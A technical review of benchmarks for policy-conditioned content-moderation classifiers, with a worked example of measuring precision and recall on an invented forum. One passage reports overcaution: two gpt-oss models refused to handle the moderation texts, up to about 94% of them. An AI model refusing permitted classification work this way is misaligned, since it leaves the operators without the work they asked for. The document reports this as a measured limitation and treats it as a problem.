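| Esports chat | Hate over sexual orientation or religion; insults over gender; disability discrimination | 408 | 51% | 2 points |
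| Coding forum | Prejudice over gender or nationality; insults over appearance; hate in general | 342 | 45% | 7 points |

The models did better under rule sets that forbid more, as the simpler explanation predicts. The coding forum may be an exception, because the paper describes "general" both as content without a target and as covering all targets. If the ban on general hate covers hate against any group, the coding forum's count rises to at least 747, and its low score needs another explanation. One of the paper's appendices numbers the rule sets differently from the main text, so some scores may belong to another setting.

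Given these counts, a model that ignored the rules and flagged all 1,400 texts with any potential violation would have at most about 35% precision and 52% F1 on esports chat. GPT-4.1's precision was 51%, well above the 35% limit, so it was using the rules at least partly. DeepSeek-v3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had F1 scores of 56–57%, a little above the 52% limit. GPT-4o mini and two Qwen models had F1 scores between 44% and 50%, so they may have done little more than flag whatever looked offensive.

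Safety training clearly interfered with two models, which Dong and colleagues left out of the main results because the models kept refusing to handle the material. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave no usable answer for 13–46% of the texts, depending on the rule set, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b gave none for about 94% of them in three of the four settings.

The wording of the rules may be another cause. The prompt names actions and targets without defining them, so it doesn't specify where prejudice ends and hate begins. The news livestream's rules prohibit hate based on nationality but not prejudice. A model that flags a nasty stereotype there may be applying a broader definition of "hate" than the labellers did.

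Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised average F1 by 3 points across the six models. One example showed an insult that the rules allowed. If the main problem were that models flag insults even when the rules allow them, that example should have helped a lot on esports chat, but the gain was only 2 points. This is weak evidence against the safety-training explanation, since one example may not be enough to override a tendency learned in training.

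### Removing the rule that the content breaks

A more direct way to test whether a classifier's habits override the rules is to take an unsafe text and delete from the policy only the rule it breaks. The correct label then changes from "unsafe" to "safe" for every item, so the result doesn't depend on how common violations are.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran this test on three systems. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, correctly changed its verdict to "safe" under the edited policy 64% of the time, and 82% of the time when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a classifier trained to read policies, did so only 36% of the time.

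This is better evidence than a fall in precision that a classifier's learned ideas of harm can outweigh the written policy. However, the models were small, and the researchers were building a competing classifier. The test also assumes that no remaining rule covers the text. If a policy bans both threats and intimidation, deleting the rule on threats doesn't make a threat acceptable. Qwen3-4B followed deletions more readily than DynaGuard but was much worse at applying the full policy, with an F1 of 27% compared with DynaGuard's 57%.

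Li and colleagues also rearranged the rules, which should have no effect. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. Qwen3-4B gave consistent verdicts across different orders about 80% of the time, or 89% with reasoning. The two tests should be used together, because a model whose verdicts change at random will sometimes appear to respond to a deleted rule.

### Whether reasoning helps

Dong and colleagues recommend turning off step-by-step reasoning for moderation by rules, but their results on changing rules are mixed. With reasoning on, average F1 rose from 60% to 65% for DeepSeek-v3.1 and fell from 57% to 55% for GLM-4.5. DeepSeek's gain was larger than the average gain from adding examples.

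The recommendation is based mostly on response time and on another task in the same benchmark, in which models had to name every kind of violation in a text. Both models did worse on that task when they reasoned. Reasoning also increased DeepSeek's time per answer from 10 seconds to 70, which would be far too slow for a live chat. But reasoning helped one model and hurt the other at following a changed rule, so the results don't show that reasoning harms that ability.

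Newer results suggest it depends on how complicated the policy is. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots with three policies. The simplest has rules that a model can apply one by one. The next adds exceptions and conditions, so that one rule can cancel or tighten another. The hardest has the same structure but uses invented concepts, which a model can learn only from the policy. An answer is exactly right only if it lists every violated rule and no others.

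The table shows results for GPT-5.5, which had the best overall score. The last column is the per-rule accuracy that would produce the exact-match score if errors were independent. It comes from the *p*ⁿ formula, which also applies to gpt-oss-safeguard's 46.3%.

| Policy | Average number of rules | Exactly right | Implied accuracy per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 16 | 54.0% | 96% |
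| With exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 96% |
| With invented concepts | 33 | 12.9% | 94% |

The researchers interpret the first drop as a sign that exceptions and conditions are hard. For GPT-5.5, the longer list of rules could explain nearly all of the drop. Other models did struggle, including the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model, which fell from 38.6% to 2.0%. That implies a fall from 94% to 87% per rule. When the researchers organised the relevant parts of the policy and asked the model about one rule at a time, its score recovered to 42.3%. Its main difficulty seems to have been keeping track of the whole policy.

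Exact matching also makes errors in the answer key matter more. Language models wrote the policies and voted on the labels, and experts agreed with over 90% of the judgments they sampled. If 98% of the individual labels were correct and the errors were independent, only about half of the answer keys for the hardest policies would be entirely correct.

Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the maximum made little difference with separate rules. On a score that gives credit for near misses, the increase added 5.5 points with exceptions and conditions and 14.5 points with invented concepts. GMP's rule sets have only four or five rules and no exceptions, so the models it tested may have had little to work out. A platform with a short list of bans could reasonably skip the reasoning, but one with a policy like Meta's on hate probably shouldn't.

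Some mistakes had nothing to do with the length of the policy. Even with separate rules, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated the chatbot as endorsing a claim that the chatbot had denied or attributed to someone else. Gligorić and colleagues found the same confusion of use and mention in GPT-4.

### Three criteria for the same message

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether models can keep different reasons for removing a message apart. They used three criteria:

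- Surface expression: offensive or otherwise sensitive language is explicit, repeated, severe or dominant.
- Intent: the author expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour.
- Practical instructions: the text itself explains how to carry out harmful behaviour. Asking for instructions doesn't count.

The question "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" is unsafe under the intent criterion and safe under the instructions criterion, because it makes a request but gives no method. Llama 3.1 70B labeled it unsafe under both. The second label was a mistake, because the wording given to the model explicitly classed a mere request as safe.

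Existing datasets don't have separate labels for these criteria. The researchers therefore created them with a method called DECO, short for Diagnostic Evaluation of Content. GPT-4.1 gave each text six scores from 0 to 10, without seeing the criteria:

- *f*₁: how much sensitive language it contains
- *f*₂: how far it deals with harm
- *f*₃: how strongly the author supports or wants what the text describes
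- *f*₄: how far it sets out steps or methods
- *f*₅: how vivid and concrete its details are
- *f*₆: how far the author criticises the subject, keeps a distance from it or reports it neutrally

Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels. A text is unsafe under each criterion if:

- Surface expression: *f*₁ > 2
- Intent: *f*₂ > 3, *f*₃ > 3 and *f*₃ − *f*₆ > 2
- Instructions: *f*₂ > 3, and either *f*₄ > 4 or *f*₅ > 4

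Each model judged every text under one criterion at a time. For any two criteria, let *S* be the set of texts with the same label under both and *D* the set with different labels. Let *c*(*x*) be 1 if the model gets both verdicts on text *x* right and 0 otherwise. Then:

same-label pair accuracy = (1/|*S*|) Σ *c*(*x*), summed over the texts in *S*

different-label pair accuracy = (1/|*D*|) Σ *c*(*x*), summed over the texts in *D*

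The texts in *D* are flip pairs, so a model that ignores the criterion scores 0 on them. But a model could do well on *D* by always answering "unsafe" to the intent question and "safe" to the instructions question, if most flips go that way. That model would score 0 on *S*, so the test needs both measures.

The table compares intent with instructions. ToxicChat contains messages from real conversations with a chatbot. Ordinary accuracy is agreement with ToxicChat's original labels. The last column gives the range over the other three datasets: one of news-site comments, one of social media posts, and OpenAI's 2022 moderation set.

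| Model | Ordinary accuracy, ToxicChat | Same-label pairs, ToxicChat | Different-label pairs, ToxicChat | Different-label pairs, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 24% | 7% | 25–47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 59% | 17% | 29–53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 43% | 6% | 22–38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 56% | 15% | 24–31% |

On ToxicChat, every model did worse than random guessing on the flip pairs. Zhang, Peng and Loftin conclude that models often merge harmful intent and harmful instructions into one judgment, as Llama did with the question about murder. The contrast with ordinary accuracy is less striking than it looks, because few messages were unsafe under the original labels. Llama's and Qwen's accuracy, recall and F1 imply that the share was only about 6–8%, so a model that called everything safe would have been right at least 92% of the time.

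The low scores on texts that have the same label under both criteria are also a reason for caution. A model doesn't need to tell the criteria apart to judge these texts correctly, yet Gemini got both verdicts right on only 24% of them, about as often as random guessing would. Either Gemini understood the criteria very differently from the researchers, or something is wrong with the labels.

The labels may be unreliable because they come from another model's scores, and the formula for instructions lets vivid detail substitute for steps. A graphic murder scene in a story could score high on *f*₂ and *f*₅ and so count as instructions, even though it wouldn't help anyone commit murder. The benchmark would then mark a model wrong for correctly calling the scene safe.

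The intent criterion is also loosely worded. The models had to look for support for "real-world sensitive behaviours", and a message about wanting consensual sex might seem to qualify. The people who checked the labels had longer guidelines that classed such a message as safe, so their agreement with the labels doesn't show that the models' shorter instructions led to the same answer.

In that check, five people with a background in language technology labelled 200 texts from the four datasets:

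| Criterion | Agreement between people | Average agreement with the labels | Majority's agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface expression | 70% | 77% | 82% |
| Intent | 71% | 80% | 84% |
| Instructions | 83% | 92% | 98% |

People seem to agree more with the labels than with each other, partly because the two comparisons treated "uncertain" answers differently. When one person answered "uncertain" and another "safe", that counted as a disagreement between them, but the comparison with the labels left out "uncertain" answers.

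Imperfect labels can't easily explain scores as low as 6–17%, though. If the majority agrees with the intent label 84% of the time and with the instructions label 98% of the time, it should agree with both on roughly 82% of texts. The labels could be worse on ToxicChat than in the pooled sample, but they would have to be much worse to explain these scores. The choice of cut-offs doesn't explain them either, because with stricter cut-offs the four models still got between 4% and 14% of the ToxicChat flip pairs right.

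A bigger problem is that some of the published numbers are inconsistent. Every model is scored against the same labels, so the share of ToxicChat messages on which two criteria agree should be the same for every model. But for surface expression and instructions, Gemini's scores require the criteria to agree on less than a fifth of the messages, while Qwen's require agreement on more than a third. The researchers may have handled refusals or invalid answers differently in the two sets of results. Until they explain the mismatch, the exact ToxicChat percentages are doubtful. The weakness itself is more credible, because all four models also had trouble separating intent from instructions on the other three datasets.

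## Image benchmarks that change the rule and keep the picture

An anatomical drawing can be allowed on a site for medical students and forbidden in an app for young children, so pictures can form flip pairs just as texts can. Pictures are harder to test, though, because a classifier that gets one wrong may have misapplied the rule or failed to recognize what the picture shows. Three benchmarks from 2026 deal with this problem in different ways.

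### From pictures to facts to labels

*PolicyShiftGuard*, published in July, presents a classifier of that name and a benchmark called PolicyShiftBench. To build the benchmark, three AI models answered 53 yes-or-no questions about each picture, such as whether it shows a readable licence plate, a cannabis leaf or a medical illustration. Code then applied the policies to the majority answers to label each picture safe or unsafe.

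The 28 policies fall into seven categories: nudity, violence, regulated goods, brands and copyright, cultural and religious sensitivity, privacy, and text inside pictures. Each policy suits a particular setting, such as a children's channel, an online pharmacy or a news archive.

Take an anatomical drawing from a textbook. Two of its recorded facts matter here. Let *G* mean that it shows genitals or female nipples, and *M* that it is medical or educational material. Both are true, and the other nudity facts are all false. The relevant parts of two policies are:

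family policy: block if *G*

medical policy: block if *G* and not *M*

The family policy blocks the drawing and the medical policy allows it. The facts are the same in both cases, so only the difference in policy can explain the different decisions.

Each prompt contains one picture and seven policies, one from each category. The correct answer is "unsafe" if any of the seven blocks the picture. If the drawing has a publisher's logo and the prompt's brand policy bans logos, the answer is "unsafe" even with the medical policy in place.

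The benchmark has 2,000 prompts built from 265 pictures, and all but three of the pictures are safe in some prompts and unsafe in others. Half of the prompts use 16 policies that also appear in PolicyShiftGuard's training data, though with different pictures. The other half use 12 policies that were held out of training. The family policy is in the first group and the medical policy is in the second, so the benchmark doesn't score those two against each other. It could pair the family policy with one for creative communities, which also exempts medical pictures.

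### The Policy Shift Score

The Policy Shift Score (PSS) gives credit only when a model gets both sides of a flip pair right, like the different-label pair accuracy in DECO. For a picture *x* and a category *c*, let *F*(*x*, *c*) be the set of all pairs of prompts about that picture and category whose correct answers differ. Let *y* be the correct answer to a prompt and *ŷ* the model's answer. The score for the picture and category is

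*s*(*x*, *c*) = (1/|*F*(*x*, *c*)|) Σ **1**[*ŷᵢ* = *yᵢ*] · **1**[*ŷⱼ* = *yⱼ*], summed over the pairs (*i*, *j*) in *F*(*x*, *c*)

where **1**[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. PSS is the average of *s*(*x*, *c*) over every picture and category with at least one flip pair. Averaging in two steps keeps a picture with many prompts from dominating the result.

Suppose one prompt allows a picture and three block it. All three flip pairs then include the allowing prompt, so a model that answers "unsafe" to all four prompts scores 0 for the picture, even though it got three of them right.

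A model that always answers "unsafe" has a PSS of 0, because it is wrong on one side of every pair. Its F1 looks respectable, however. Half the prompts are violations, so its precision is 50% and its recall 100%, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 67%

Answering each prompt by tossing a fair coin gives a PSS of about 25 (½ × ½ for each pair) and an F1 of about 50%. Coin tossing therefore has a higher PSS but a lower F1 than the model that never changes its answer.

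The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B behaved almost exactly like the model that always answers "unsafe". On the familiar policies, it had 50% accuracy, an F1 of 66% and a PSS of 2. GPT-5.4 had a lower F1 (58%) but a higher PSS (43).

### How well models follow the changed rule

The table shows averages over the two halves of the benchmark.

| Model | F1 | PSS | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6% | 1.6 | 0.3 seconds |
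| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8% | 18.8 | 1.1 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 48.1% | 18.6 | 0.1 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-35B with reasoning | 52.4% | 29.8 | 13 seconds |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5 | 1.0 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6 | 6.0 seconds |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1 | 0.2 seconds |

Llama Guard 4's accuracy and F1 imply that it flagged only about 11% of the prompts and answered "safe" to the rest. Reasoning helped Qwen3.5, but it took 13 seconds, which is a long delay to add to every upload.

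PolicyShiftGuard-7B had an advantage over the others because its training labels came from the same questions and the same kind of code as the test labels. This helped less on held-out policies, where its F1 was 67.0%, compared with 86.8% on familiar ones. The F1 of a smaller version, PolicyShiftGuard-3B, fell from 85.6% to 47.8%. GPT-5.4's F1 was the same on both halves and Gemini's rose from 67.0% to 74.2%, so the held-out half isn't harder in general. Gemini beat PolicyShiftGuard-7B on F1 for the held-out policies, though its PSS was still lower.

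A single policy accounts for about half of the larger model's drop. The policy is for a bank's identity checks and blocks every picture that does not show an identity document or bank card, even a photograph of a beach. PolicyShiftGuard-7B got 15% of the prompts with this policy right, compared with 51% for GPT-5.4 and 92% for Gemini. Without those prompts, PolicyShiftGuard-7B's F1 on held-out policies would be about 76%.

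The other held-out policies are much closer to the ones the classifier was trained on. One of them blocks hard drugs and pictures of people consuming any substance, while a training policy blocks those and cannabis. The identity-check policy, by contrast, reverses the usual logic, which no training policy in the privacy category does. This suggests that the classifier learned to recombine familiar bans better than to apply an arbitrary rule.

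PSS doesn't reflect this failure. A model that almost always answered "safe" got none of the 150 identity-check prompts right, so all of them seem to be violations. They therefore form no flip pairs, which helps explain why PolicyShiftGuard-7B's PSS was nearly as high on held-out policies (70.4) as on familiar ones (73.8). Testers need to measure accuracy on each policy as well as PSS.

Accuracy by category is less useful here because the labels within each category are lopsided. On the familiar brand policy, the model that almost always answers "safe" scored 100%, and the one that almost always answers "unsafe" scored 0%. This imbalance weakens *PolicyShiftGuard*'s conclusion that many models find nudity and violence easier than brands or text.

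### What the human scores measure

People judged the same kind of prompts without seeing the answers and matched the benchmark's code-generated labels 88% of the time on familiar policies and 90% on held-out ones. These figures don't show how many of the labels are correct, because a mismatch can be the person's mistake or the benchmark's.

In a separate check, reviewers saw each label and judged 95% of them reasonable. People tend to agree with an answer they have already seen, so the true share of reasonable labels may be a little lower. Both checks were internal.

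The benchmark has no human PSS, but human accuracy gives a rough estimate of it. At 88% accuracy, people would get about 77% of flip pairs right if their mistakes were independent. PolicyShiftGuard-7B comes close to that on familiar policies, with a PSS of 73.8.

### Training on matched pairs

PolicyShiftGuard's training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from 3,000 prompts with their correct answers. The researchers shuffled the policies and changed their labels so the model couldn't rely on a policy's position or label.

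The second stage uses 1,908 matched pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same picture, but one has a policy that blocks it and the other a policy that allows it. Besides rewarding correct answers, the training adds a penalty called the pair loss:

*L* = max(0, *m* − [*s*(block) − *s*(allow)])

Here *s*(block) and *s*(allow) are the model's scores for "unsafe" under the blocking and allowing policies, and *m* is a chosen margin. The penalty is zero when *s*(block) exceeds *s*(allow) by at least *m*. A model that reacts only to the picture gives both prompts the same score, so it always receives the full penalty.

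Removing the pair loss lowered average F1 from 76.9% to 59.2% for the larger model and from 66.7% to 56.1% for the smaller one. The larger model's 17.7-point drop overstates the second stage's contribution. The complete second stage raised that model's F1 by 4 points, from 72.9% after the first stage, while training on the pairs without the pair loss reduced it from 72.9% to 59.2%.

The second stage raised the larger model's PSS on held-out policies from 57.5 to 70.4 but lowered it on familiar ones from 83.1 to 73.8. A platform that never changes its rules might therefore prefer the model from the first stage.

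### Changing the picture as well as the policy

Piao, Yan and colleagues introduced SafeEditBench in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (March 2026). They used Google's image editor, Nano Banana, to make a harmless version of each harmful picture, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. The rest of the scene stayed the same, so a classifier had to detect the detail that mattered. People then labelled the pictures under five policies, from L1 (the most permissive) to L5 (the strictest).

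The benchmark is small. The paper describes 62 pairs of pictures, and its reported accuracies under L1 are consistent with 118 scored pictures. The share of unsafe pictures ranges from 0% under L1 to 59% under L5. L1 bans some things, such as sending someone a threat along with their address and a photograph of a weapon, but none of the benchmark's pictures violates it.

The table gives accuracy for L1, where F1 would be meaningless without any violations, and F1 for the other policies.

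| System | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 100% | 0% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| GLM-4V-9B | 0% | 15% | 28% | 68% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47% | 21% | 37% | 71% | 70% |
| Same, fine-tuned on L1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same, fine-tuned on L5 | 41% | 19% | 41% | 73% | 84% |
| Same, reinforcement learning on L5 | 42% | 18% | 38% | 72% | 73% |

After fine-tuning on L1, the model labeled everything safe, which is unsurprising because L1 has no unsafe examples. After fine-tuning on L5, it lost 7 points on L1, or eight pictures, and about 1 point on L2, but improved on L3 and L4. Piao and colleagues describe the drops on L1 and L2 as severe, which overstates them.

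*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* also argues that models do well under the conventional policies, L3 and L4, and badly under the counterintuitive ones, L1 and L5. The scores don't support this, since GLM-4V and the original Qwen model both did far better on L5 than on L3. F1 mostly rises with the share of pictures that a policy forbids. Always answering "unsafe" would earn an F1 of about 74% on L5, slightly more than GLM-4V scored there. Under L1, GLM-4V did flag every picture. L4 isn't very conventional either, since its full text, in the paper's supplement, bans questioning the legitimacy of the state's mandate to govern.

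The edited pairs have a weakness too, because a model trained on them could learn to treat traces of editing as a sign of safety. Nano Banana refuses to create explicit harmful content, so the researchers could only edit unsafe images into safe ones. They trained one model on such pairs, and it did better than the original Qwen model under three of the five policies and worse under the other two.

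SafeEditBench is also an outside test for PolicyShiftGuard, because other people chose the pictures and labels. PolicyShiftGuard-7B averaged 61.7% over the five policies, compared with 48.7% for the model it started from, so at least some of what it learned carries over to policies written in a different style.

### Testing the steps before the verdict

A classifier can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, so *RuleSafe-VL*, from May, tests the steps that lead to the verdict. It splits rules from the published policies of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 smaller rules on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injuries. Some describe the content, some the setting, and others a purpose that can justify the content.

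They also recorded 92 relations between rules, of four types:

- Override: one rule cancels another, as when a ban on violent images has an exception for raising awareness.
- Threshold: one rule makes another stricter or more lenient.
- Gating: one rule applies only if another condition is met first.
- Independent: both rules matter, but neither affects the other.

The benchmark has 2,166 cases, each with a picture and a text. Of these, 918 contain enough information for a verdict. The other 1,248 are "underdetermined", meaning a missing fact could change the outcome.

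Suppose a policy bans pictures of open wounds except in medical teaching, and a post shows a wound with the caption "Day three". The model first has to identify which of the policy's individual rules the post meets. In a separate task, it is given only the policy and has to identify how the rules relate. The correct answer is that the teaching exception overrides the ban. The model then has to identify the post as underdetermined, because nothing reveals its purpose. Finally, it is given the audience and purpose and has to reach a verdict. The post complies if the purpose is medical and violates the policy if there is no special purpose.

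Every row of the table except the last reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible label. In the last row, a case counts as correct only if the model gets it right in every context supplied.

| Task | Best model | Its score | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rules apply | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| How the rules interact | Gemini 3.1 | 64.8% | 86.7% |
| Whether the evidence suffices | Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.5% | 88.9% |
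| Verdict in a given context | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1% | 91.5% |
| Right in every context | Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.4% | 84.2% |

The last row is the closest to PSS, since the model has to change its verdict when the context requires it. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right in every context for only 2.1% of cases. Its macro-F1 for single contexts was 36%, near the 33% a model would get by always giving the same answer on a balanced set.

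The low scores on how rules interact are harder to interpret. A model needs to know the researchers' scheme to label a relation "gating" or "threshold", and it could apply an exception correctly without being able to name it. LLaVAGuard-7B, a safety classifier, scored 55.9% on identifying which rules apply and 4.7% on identifying how they interact. *RuleSafe-VL* takes this as a sign that safety training can leave a model unable to reason about policy structure.

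Such a model may also have lost some of its ability to follow unfamiliar instructions. Piao and colleagues found this in QwenGuard-7B, a related classifier. When they asked it to count incoming cars and reply with a single letter, it described the street and assessed whether the picture was safe.

Models had difficulty judging whether the evidence was sufficient, even when they were given the small rules and their relations. This help changed their scores by between −3.8 and +5.5 points. The paper suggests that the strongest models force a decision when they should wait, citing GPT-5.4's score of only 10.6% on cases where the text, the picture and both together were all insufficient. But GPT-5.4 scored only 16.2% on cases where all three were sufficient, and a model that always forced a decision would do well on those. Scores this low on a question with two answers make sense only if the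 model had to judge all three versions correctly for a case to count as correct. Random guessing would then score 12.5%, so these figures are weak evidence about whether the model forces decisions.

The reference labels depend partly on AI as well. GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 each labelled every case twice, and experts settled the cases where the four labels differed. When all four agreed, the experts checked only a random sample of 300. A mistake that both models make could therefore remain in the labels and would favour Claude Opus 4.6 in the test.

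### What coded rules leave out

Coded rules are useful for testing because anyone can trace a label back to the facts and the rule behind it, and a changed rule produces new labels without more human work. They also resemble the black-and-white instructions that large platforms give frontline reviewers. They fit less well when a policy is vague or leaves room for discretion, or when the reviewer lacks a fact.

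A written policy can be ambiguous even when the code that applies it is clear. PolicyShiftBench's general policy for social media allows medical content, but its ban on visible genitals makes exceptions only for art, culture and sport. A reader could allow the anatomical drawing under the first clause or block it under the second. The code blocks it, so a model that allowed it would lose credit for a reasonable reading.

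The factual questions about a picture can also be vague. Two people could easily disagree about whether it contains a sexually suggestive act, or whether a product is a knockoff, which depends on "the intent to deceive rather than satirize". The three models that recorded the facts agreed on 97.5% of their answers, but most of the questions are easy, since few pictures contain a syringe or a passport. The remaining 2.5% averages more than one disputed fact per picture.

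SafeEditBench keeps the vague wording and lets annotators interpret it. L4, for example, bans content that "aesthetically glorifies sadness", which can't be judged from a list of visible objects. This is closer to the wording of many real policies, but the labels depend on the annotators' taste, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed.

Discretion is harder to include in a benchmark. PolicyShiftBench doesn't record whether a picture is newsworthy enough for an exception like Meta's, and its only answers are "safe" and "unsafe", so a model can't escalate a case. *RuleSafe-VL* leaves out rules that depend on a user's history. It also excludes cases that remained ambiguous after expert review, which are often the ones a platform most needs help with.

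PolicyShiftBench treats facts missing from the picture as absent. The three models had to answer yes or no from the picture alone, and any fact without a majority would have counted as "no". If a doctor posts a clinical photograph of genitals without a caption, the models may record that it isn't medical, and the medical policy then blocks it. The label is too strict in that case because the models missed an exception, and it would be too lenient if they missed a violation.

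RuleSafe-VL handles this better with its "underdetermined" label, although the contexts it supplies cover only the audience and the purpose and are always true. PolicyShiftBench could add something similar with little extra work. The models could answer "can't tell", and the code could then run the rule once with the fact true and once with it false. If the two verdicts differed, the correct answer would be to escalate.

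## How to evaluate a classifier for a given policy and review process

Each platform has its own rules, reviewers and mix of posts, so it has to run its own test to find out how well a classifier will work there, rather than rely on benchmark scores. Larkfield, an invented discussion forum used here as an example, receives a million comments a month and is considering a classifier that takes its written policy as input.

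### Fixing the policy, context and review setting

Larkfield bans attacks on people over characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation, including slurs used as attacks. The ban has two exceptions. People may repeat a slur to report or condemn abuse, and they may use a slur for their own group positively if the comment makes this clear.

Before anyone labels a comment, Larkfield saves this text as version 3 and stops editing it. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also ties every label to a fixed version of the policy. Without that link, a label that was correct under last year's rules can look like a mistake after the rules change.

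The context is the comment, the comment it replies to and the thread title. The reviewers are trained moderators who have about a minute per comment, may consider the writer's purpose, and can answer "violation", "no violation" or "cannot decide". The classifier receives the same text as the reviewers. If only the reviewers could read the whole thread, the test would count errors caused by missing context as bad judgment by the classifier. Larkfield can measure the effect of missing context separately by having reviewers judge some comments again with the full thread.

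### Recording disagreement

Two reviewers label each of 3,000 comments without seeing each other's answers or the classifier's. On 240 comments they disagree or at least one can't decide, so a specialist looks for the reason:

- In 150 cases, a reviewer misread the comment or the policy, and the specialist corrects the label.
- In 60 cases, the policy is unclear. For example, it doesn't say whether quoting a slur to make fun of the person who said it counts as condemning it. Larkfield clarifies the wording, saves it as version 4 and has reviewers relabel every comment that the change could affect.
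- In 30 cases, the verdict depends on facts that nobody has. These keep the label "cannot decide", like the "underdetermined" cases in *RuleSafe-VL*.

Reviewers may agree closely because they have all learned the same wrong reading of the policy, so Tian and colleagues also compare their labels with a set labelled by experts. Disagreement among reviewers may mean the policy is unclear, but if they agree with each other and not with the experts, they probably need retraining.

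### Why precision depends on prevalence

The supplier says that its classifier has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, measured on a test set where half the comments were violations. If *r* is recall, *f* the false positive rate and *π* the prevalence, then:

precision = *rπ* / (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

| Share of content that violates the policy | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 83% |
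| 1% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 4% |

Larkfield gets 1,000,000 comments a month, of which 1%, or 10,000, are violations. The classifier catches 9,000 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990,000 comments, or 19,800. Only 31% of its flags are correct, although its error rates match those the supplier advertised.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a real example from outside moderation. A detector had an average precision of 95.5% on two datasets where nearly every item was a true case. On a third dataset, where only 10.5% of items were true cases, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% the formula had predicted.

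Moderation classifiers can have the same problem. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran several on 3,000 random Polish prompts to AI systems and had people judge each flag by that classifier's own categories. Their own classifier's flags were correct 78% of the time, and Llama Guard 3 8B's were correct 14% of the time. According to *Baszta* (2026), rankings from test sets full of harmful text don't carry over to random prompts like these, because a classifier that flags a lot of text can have a high F1 on the test set and very low precision in use.

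### Sampling rare violations

A random sample of 3,000 comments would contain only about 30 violations, too few to measure recall well. Larkfield therefore uses its old keyword filter to divide the month's comments into a small group with high scores and a large group with low scores, and samples the first group more heavily.

| | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in the month | 40,000 | 960,000 |
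| Comments sampled | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Comments that each sampled one represents | 40 | 480 |
| Violations in the sample | 214 | 3 |
| Violations that the new classifier flagged | 201 | 2 |
| Other comments that it flagged | 195 | 25 |

Simply adding up the sample would give a precision of 203 out of 423, or 48%. That is too high, because the sample contains far more violations than ordinary traffic does. To correct it, Larkfield gives each comment a weight *wᵢ* equal to the number of comments it represents. Let *vᵢ* be 1 for a violation and *kᵢ* be 1 for a comment the classifier flagged, and 0 otherwise. Then:

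precision = Σ *wᵢvᵢkᵢ* / Σ *wᵢkᵢ*

recall = Σ *wᵢvᵢkᵢ* / Σ *wᵢvᵢ*

The weighted precision is 9,000 / 28,800, or 31%, and the weighted recall is 9,000 / 10,000, or 90%. These figures count the 30 undecided comments as allowed. If all 30 are in the high-score group and the classifier flagged 20 of them, counting them as violations would give a precision of 34% and a recall of 88%, so Larkfield should report both sets of figures.

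*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day. A post's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, but every post has some chance. Using the score made violations 6 to 11 times more common in the sample. Relying on it too heavily can make the estimate less precise, because a few low-score posts then carry very large weights. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the margin of error 2.9 times as wide as it was with the score itself.

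Larkfield's sample has a milder form of this problem. It contains one missed violation with a low score, which stands for 480 comments. If samples like this contained five such violations on average, recall would be only about 75%, and Larkfield would still see one or none about 4% of the time. To estimate recall more precisely, Larkfield would have to label more low-score comments.

Labelling mistakes also matter more when violations are rare. If reviewers wrongly call 0.2% of harmless comments violations, they will create about four false violations among the 2,000 low-score comments, more than the three they found. A specialist should recheck all three. Dobi and colleagues also give a standard correction for prevalence:

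true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Here *r* is the labellers' recall and *f* is their false positive rate. If Larkfield's reviewers catch 95% of violations and wrongly mark 0.2% of other comments as violations, a measured prevalence of 1% means a true prevalence of about 0.84%.

### Reporting each policy and each exception

Larkfield also has policies on threats and spam, and it should test each one separately, since an easy policy can hide poor results on a hard one. Exceptions need their own results too. Larkfield searches its archive for slurs and collects 150 comments of each of three kinds:

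| Comments | Correct verdict | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting or condemning abuse | Allow | 60 of 150 |
| Positive use by a member of the group | Allow | 75 of 150 |
| Attacks with the same slurs | Violation | 141 of 150 |

The classifier wrongly flags 40% of the comments that report or condemn abuse. If Larkfield receives 3,000 such comments a month, that makes 1,200 mistakes, or 6% of all its false positives. Fixing every one would lower the overall false positive rate only from 2.00% to 1.88%, so a platform that looked only at the overall rate would probably miss them. The 450 test comments aren't a random sample, so Larkfield keeps them out of its estimates for ordinary traffic.

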